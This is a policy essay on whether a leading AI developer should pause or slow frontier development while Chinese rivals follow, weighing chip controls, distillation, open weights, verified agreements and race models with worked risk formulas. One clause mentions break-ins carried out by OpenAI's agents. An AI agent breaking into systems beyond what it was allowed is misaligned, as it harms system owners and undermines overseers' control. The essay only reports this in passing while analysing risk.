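China could do far more to limit such releases because it can act before a developer publishes the weights. According to FDD, the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed export controls on both closed and open models. Under the controls discussed, less capable models would need only a simple licence, while stronger ones would face tighter control and monitoring. It isn't clear how a licence could work for a file that anyone can copy, except by preventing its publication.

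Opponents of restrictions have considerable industry support, including from the 25 companies that signed July's open letter. Their warning that limits would let China dominate the field is a strong argument against America acting alone on models well behind the frontier. It is weaker for the most dangerous models, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release if it proves more harmful than expected. A limit based on tests of a model's hacking or biology abilities would leave most open models unrestricted, though someone would still have to choose the tests and set the threshold.

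### Pauses that adjust to the followers

A leader can also design the pause to end before followers get too close. In the simplest version, the leader resumes once a follower comes within a stated distance. Amodei's limit on slowing down is similar, since he would let American companies slow only as far as their lead allows.

The leader has to resume while the gap is still larger than the lead it wants to keep, because a new training run takes time. Suppose the leader starts eight months ahead, half the follower's progress comes from its own work, and the leader needs three months to produce a new model. To have a two-month lead when that model is ready, the leader must resume when the gap is about four months, which happens roughly four and a half months into the halt. If the follower might have an unreleased model that is a month better than its public one, the leader should resume when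 the gap appears to be five months, which shortens the halt to a little over three months.

The rule also needs to specify how to measure the gap. In July, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on one index and about five months behind on another, so the same rule could have ended the pause or let it continue, depending on the index used. Secret test questions would make the result harder to manipulate, but a follower could still hide its progress by not releasing its best model.

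Slowing down instead of stopping avoids some of these problems, because the leader keeps a training programme running and can speed up again without a long delay. The table above suggests that, with strong limits on chips and distillation, the leader could go at about half speed and still keep half its lead. Without those limits, it would have to stay close to full speed to keep the same share.

### Agreements that let others catch up

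Every measure discussed so far is meant to keep followers behind. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite. It describes a future where the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, so that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

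Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and all participants can see one another's AI research. Other companies and countries are meant to catch up until many are near the frontier, because the plan is designed to prevent both a loss of human control and a monopoly over superintelligence by a few executives or officials. The agreement begins with the United States and China and later includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

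The plan relies on inspecting compute. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing it. One way to make this possible is to install a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

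The drawback of openness is that a secret project could use everyone else's methods. According to the plan, such a project would have too few chips to keep up. This seems right for the first few years but less certain later. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could match a completely frozen frontier in roughly two and a half to four years, even without adding chips. A slowdown lasting until 2040 therefore has to let the frontier keep moving, restrict research on methods, or find nearly all the hidden chips.

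An agreement would also have to raise safety standards. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Shared research would at least let others see which developers were skimping on safety.

If China refuses Plan A, American companies would slow down together without it under a "domestic-first" variant that tilmanr and Schaeffer support. Because this is a partial pause, it needs the chip and distillation measures that a full agreement could relax.

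One objection to the domestic-first version is that it weakens the United States' bargaining position. If American companies are going to slow down anyway, China can narrow the gap without accepting inspectors and has less reason to sign an agreement. Anthropic's paper similarly argues that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Lifland's proposal partly answers this objection because he would pause to start negotiations and resume development if they failed. The United States could also keep its chip controls during the slowdown and offer to relax them in return for verification. But China has to believe the threat to resume, which becomes less credible as the American lead shrinks and domestic support for the pause grows.

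Chip controls could make an agreement harder for two other reasons. If the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold the country back, it may not trust American promises about safety. And as China's own chip industry improves, China would have less to gain from a deal that offers American chips. Neither problem makes controls a mistake, but both are reasons to use them as a bargaining tool early in negotiations, while China still wants American chips.

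### Using the lag to prepare defences

If followers will get a dangerous ability whatever the leader does, the lag still gives defenders time to prepare. The leader can show them what its model can do, and they can repair weaknesses before others have a similar model.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best example of giving partners time to prepare. The company reports that with access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. Anthropic's partners had the model for six and a half months before Moonshot launched a comparable one. They could have had it for nearly eight if Anthropic had given them access when its own employees started using it. Giving partners earlier access can therefore add weeks of preparation without slowing any follower.

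Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the patch. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, as Ament and colleagues showed with their Firefox exploits. Hospitals and other slow organisations may take several months to install updates that a browser company can distribute in days. Preparing for misuse in biology would probably take even longer, since it involves stocks of protective equipment, vaccines and better outbreak detection.

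A pause gives defenders more time before a follower matches an existing model only to the extent that it leaves followers less to borrow. Its main benefit for defenders is that the leader doesn't add new dangers while they deal with existing ones. It also frees the leader's chips and staff, which it could use to find and repair flaws.

The table below lists the measures by the route each one narrows.

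| Measure | Route it narrows | Evidence so far | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and remote-access controls | Followers' own progress | Chinese developers report or expect delays | Smuggling; faster growth of Chinese chipmaking; harder negotiations |
| Account checks and monitoring | Distillation | One delayed Z.ai model; Moonshot changed teachers | Burden on honest customers; weak if one company opts out |
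| Keeping the best model internal | Distillation | Nine-week delay with Mythos Preview | Lost income; a more attractive target for thieves |
| Securing weights and secrets | Theft and leaks | Leaders still vulnerable to states | Slower research; years to reach the highest levels |
| Publishing less research | Followers' use of published ideas | Rough estimates only | Less outside scrutiny; safety methods spread more slowly |
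| Limits on open weights | Open-weight releases | None for American limits on Chinese models | Lost benefits of open models; needs China's cooperation |
| Resuming at a stated distance | None; limits the loss of lead | Untested | Hard to measure the gap; short pauses |
| Verified agreement | All, for members | Untested for AI | Hidden projects; requires trust and inspection |

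## Judging whether the delay does more harm than good

A pause gives the leader time to make its next system safer, but it also shrinks the leader's lead, which makes a less careful follower more likely to build the first dangerous system. The pause does more harm than good only if the second effect is larger.

### Comparing the risk with and without a pause

The simplest comparison assumes that the first developer to build a system at the dangerous level determines whether a disaster follows. Let *q* be the chance that a follower gets there first, *r* the chance of disaster if the leader does, and *f* the chance of disaster if the follower does. The subscript 0 means no pause and 1 means a pause. Without the pause, the total risk is

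(1 − q₀)r₀ + q₀f.

With it, the total risk is

(1 − q₁)r₁ + q₁f + m,

where *m* is the extra risk that comes from waiting. People keep using existing models during a pause, for example, and those models can still do harm.

Nobody knows the real values, but invented ones show how the comparison works. Suppose a pause cuts the leader's risk from 10% to 6%, the follower's risk is 20%, the follower has a 5% chance of being first without the pause, and waiting adds 0.5%. Without the pause, the total risk is 10.5%. If the pause raises the follower's chance of being first to 20%, the total is

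0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.5% = 9.3%,

so the pause helps. If it raises that chance to 35%, the total is 11.4%, and the pause does harm. The break-even point is

(10.5 − 6 − 0.5) ÷ (20 − 6) ≈ 29%.

The table shows how far the follower's chance of being first can rise before the pause does harm, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Leader's risk after the pause | Follower's risk 10% | Follower's risk 20% | Follower's risk 40% |
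|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | 17% | 9% |
| 6% | 88% | 29% | 15% |
| 4% | 92% | 38% | 19% |

If the leader wastes the time, its risk stays at 10% and the pause can only do harm. With a 20% chance that the follower is first, the total risk rises to 12.5%. If the follower is as careful as the leader was before the pause, the objection mostly disappears (first column). Tests of followers' models suggest that followers were less careful than leaders about misuse in 2026, though the difference narrowed during the year. Nobody has measured how the two compare on alignment failures, so *f* is probably the least certain number in the comparison.

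*q* depends heavily on the starting lead. By the earlier estimates, a leader that starts eight months ahead would still be about three months ahead after a six-month halt, so a 20% chance of losing first place seems plausible. A leader that starts four months ahead would be roughly level with the follower by then, and its chance of losing first place would be close to half. The same pause could therefore reduce the risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

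One can also use the comparison to decide when to end a pause. Another month is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × (fall in r) > (f − r) × (rise in q) + (rise in m).

Suppose *q* has reached 10%, *r* is 7%, *f* is 20%, and one more month would raise *q* by 3 points and *m* by 0.1. The right-hand side is then about 0.5 points, so the leader would have to cut its risk by a little over half a point that month to justify the delay. The easiest safety improvements probably come early, and *q* rises faster as the gap closes, so each extra month is harder to justify than the last.

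So far, the comparison includes only disasters. Amodei also fears that China could dominate democracies with a system that works as intended. To include this, let *e* be how bad a follower's safe victory would be, from 0 for harmless to 1 for as bad as a disaster. The expected harm if the follower is first is then f + (1 − f)e. In the example, the break-even point falls from 29% to 20% if *e* is 0.1, to 11% if it is 0.5, and to 8.5% if it is 1. Someone who thinks even a safe Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster should therefore still accept a pause that raises *q* only from 5% to 8%.

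### How a close rival affects caution

The leader's risk after a pause may depend on how close its rivals are as well as on the extra time, because a close rival may make it rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams.

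Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also what it could expect to gain by winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

s = Δ ÷ e.

The leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

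A pause that narrows the lead could therefore undo some of its benefit. If pressure from a closer rival pushed the leader's risk from 6% back up to 8%, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 29% to 17%. But the formula describes only the harmful side, because it leaves out what the leader learns during the pause.

In this model, knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* compares teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, its formulas give the following risks of disaster, where μ is the highest capability a team can have.

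| Enmity and highest capability | Nobody's known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.8 | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.9 | 10% | 60% | 45% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. But when enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. This matters because *f* should describe whichever follower is likely to be first, and that may be a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI. Few of those projects have enough compute to compete at the frontier, though.

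In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another, which matters a lot for the result about information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop for good. More advanced technology brings more profit but also a higher risk of a disaster that ends both firms. When that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further development equals the rate of disaster.

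If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind for a while, and racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining. A firm also has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival may never do so. When trust is moderate, faster news can even do harm, because a firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. The two models are compatible, since knowing how close a rival is can make a developer rush, while knowing that the rival has stopped allows the developer to stop too. For a pause, verifying that others are complying is therefore more useful than publishing every detail of their progress.

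Fudenberg and Koh's next model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to pacing, because firms can slow down and speed up again. It adds a safe level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm exceeds that level. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until either the safe level or its rival catches up.

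Firms' willingness to pace depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much it earns them. Suppose profits grow at a rate *a* when both firms develop at full speed, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of that speed. If the rate of disaster above the safe level is constant, both firms do better pacing together than racing together only if that rate is at least (1 − g)a. With *a* at 10% a year and *g* at 0.6, the threshold is 4% a year. Firms that care only about profit would keep racing at any risk below that, even one the public might find appalling. Pacing also gets harder if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds.

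In both of these models, risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is, so a follower that catches up adds no danger. The models show when competitors might slow down together, but they cannot show whether it is safe to let a careless one catch up.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to a participant's private risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The experiment and a model of its results suggest that people chose unsafe development partly because of their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. People playing a short game are not very representative of an AI company, and they risked only their own payoff. Still, the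 result supports the idea that a narrower lead can affect how cautious both sides are.

### Company policies that refer to rivals

In 2023, Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

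Kaplan's reason makes sense for a single company whose competitors are equally advanced. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The risk of disaster is 8% if the most careful company builds it first and 12% if any of the others does, so the overall risk is 11%. If the careful company stops and the others continue, the overall risk rises to 12%, and what the careful company learns during its pause helps only if the others adopt it. The argument is much weaker when a law stops all four, or when the company has a large lead. Anthropic also earns money by continuing, so it has a financial interest in finding the argument convincing.

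Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

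This clause is about safeguards rather than pauses, but the reasoning is similar. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one model, a second model with the same ability adds less risk. That argument is reasonable for misuse but not for loss of control, because every badly aligned system adds its own chance of an accident. And if several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

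### The case that a partial pause is counterproductive

American officials have mostly argued that losing the lead is a greater risk than moving fast. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote the president saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and blaming unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. Garekar writes that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is too divided to act.

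*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements before criticising them. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The worry is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically.

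In the comparison's terms, these officials think *e* is high and *r* is low. Both could be true, but neither would mean that every slowdown is harmful. Even with *e* at its maximum, the invented example allowed a small increase in *q*. A pause would have no benefit if the leader's risk were already close to zero, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents make that hard to believe. Trump also suggested that winning would help address the risks. This is plausible only if the winner uses some of its lead on safety, which is what the advocates of pacing propose.

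Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win at AI either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and points out that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months.

The first point is mainly about commercial and political influence, which the risk comparison leaves out. It is a real drawback, although Qwen got its downloads without any American pause. The second point is about *q*. To show that the plan is counterproductive, Leavy would need to argue that it raises *q* by more than the safety work can justify, not just that *q* would rise.

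Dan Wang reaches a similar conclusion in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. He estimates that American companies lead by six to nine months and have about seven times as much compute as China, and he urges Americans to settle their fears about AI so they can pull further ahead. His numbers are a good argument against a year-long halt, but a weaker one against a halt of two or three months, which would leave most of such a lead intact.

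Amodei has moved between these positions. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In September, he argued that a coordinated plan could give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. The two views are compatible if the slowdown is small or other measures also slow China.

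### The case that the delay is affordable

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures cost little. He considers recent American safety bills, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report what they find and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Outside audits and chip location tracking might add another 1%.

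If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a rule that takes up 2% of US compute reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times. At the growth rates used earlier, that loss equals two or three days of the leader's progress. The effect on *q* is so small that a rule like this is worthwhile if it reduces the leader's risk by even a few hundredths of a point.

He adds that selling advanced chips to China could shrink the advantage to about twofold, so people who worry about the race should care far more about exports than safety rules. He thinks such rules might even help the United States stay ahead, because they push companies to secure their data centres and may prevent a disaster that could provoke much harsher regulation.

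This is a strong argument for regulation, but it doesn't support a unilateral halt, because a six-month halt sacrifices roughly seventy times as much progress as a 2% rise in training costs. Alexander does not use it to defend a unilateral halt, and he notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

Parrack goes further and argues that the United States has room to slow its research. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The Chinese company would then move at about 53% of the American one's speed, within the 40% to 70% range estimated earlier for a follower's own progress. Under the catch-up model, a leader could permanently keep half its lead while moving at about three-quarters of its normal speed, which supports moderate pacing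 but not a long halt.

Parrack also thinks pacing may set developers back less than it seems, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release caused by haste. Avoiding such setbacks could make up for a few weeks of extra care, but it would not make up for half a year.

His last argument is that compute stays useful even if the research lead disappears. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. It could then use several AI defenders against each attacker. The extra defenders would help against hacking, but not much if a follower lost control of a system that defenders could not contain.

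Arbel and Tokson argue in the legal publication Lawfare that AI competition is not a race. It has no finish line, they say, because each advance soon spreads to others. A country could make its lead permanent only by crippling its rival, which could provoke a nuclear war. They also think a lasting economic monopoly is unlikely, since customers switch easily between models.

If they are right, the comparison needs a different formula, because both countries eventually build dangerous systems whoever is first. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

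1 − (1 − r)(1 − f).

With the earlier numbers, this is 28% without a pause and about 25% with one. It would be 19% if there were no pause but the follower became as careful as the leader. On this view, it matters little which developer arrives first, and governments should put more effort into making followers careful than into staying ahead of them. A lead would still have some value if the leader used it to develop and share defences.

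The weak point in this argument is recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson accept that it could make a lead permanent if progress became exponential, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They wrote in May, before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That doubling is far from an endless acceleration, but it makes a lasting lead easier to imagine. Bauschard reasonably asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

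### Whether slowing the leader slows its imitators

Racing can also make followers faster. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's breakthroughs speed up its competitors, who learned from o1, for example, that reasoning models worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing is always the best choice, partly because it makes an opponent more likely to race too. In that case, *q* is already higher without a pause than it would be if the rivals were racing less.

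The catch-up model can estimate how much a halt delays the followers. Suppose the dangerous level is 12 months of the leader's normal progress away and the follower is eight months behind. Without a pause, the leader reaches that level after 12 months and the follower after 20. The table shows what happens if the leader halts for six months and then resumes at full speed, without any progress saved up.

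| Share of progress that is the follower's own | Delay to the leader | Delay to the follower | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 2.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |

In each case the follower arrives later than it would have without the pause, and the leader still arrives first. The world gets more time to prepare for both systems, while the leader loses one to four months of its head start. This is probably the best argument for a moderate partial pause. It depends on the leader resuming in time, and on the follower not gaining money, staff or stolen weights during the pause. Reducing distillation before a pause, as tilmanr and Schaeffer would like, would also mean that the pause slows the follower less, because the follower would already be borrowing less from the leader.

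### How the slowdown looks from China

The Chinese government has treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports on the commerce ministry's response to the September essay, in which Amodei also asked the US government to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Because the essay combined a call for safety with what China saw as a call for containment, it is understandable that officials focused on containment.

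Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right about China's position, a plan that promises to preserve the American lead may win support in the United States but not in China.

China is less likely to be first if it isn't trying to be, which would lower *q*. Alexander, drawing partly on personal conversations, thinks China plans to stay one or two years behind in models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He doubts that most Chinese decision-makers believe in superintelligence, though he makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. But a long American halt might change China's plan, since China would no longer need to outspend a rival that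 kept advancing.

He also notes that people in China are debating whether their country can put safety first without losing to the United States. Visible American caution might help those arguing for safety there. That would lower the follower's risk, *f*. In the invented example, reducing *f* from 20% to 10% raises the break-even point from 29% to 88%. Counting on such a large effect would be unwise, but even a modest one would matter.

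### When a pause goes wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, considers how delay itself could harm people alive now, many of whom will die of diseases that a superintelligent system might cure. He compares building such a system to a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many versions of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn much more from the real system than from weaker ones.

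About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then by a rough calculation a six-month delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by at least about 0.4 percentage points. The pause in the first example reduced the risk by 1.2 points, which is enough. A ten-year delay would need a reduction of about seven points. People who also care about future generations would accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

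Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early uses up political support before researchers have much worth studying, and the public may then refuse a second pause later, when it would help more. If a pause lasts too long, it lets less careful developers take the lead, or creates the sudden jump in capabilities that Belrose worries would follow when development resumes.

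His preferred timing also has a drawback in a partial pause. A leader that stops just before deployment has a finished and extremely dangerous model, which the most capable states could steal without having done any of the safety work. A leader that plans to pause late therefore has to improve its security before it trains that model.
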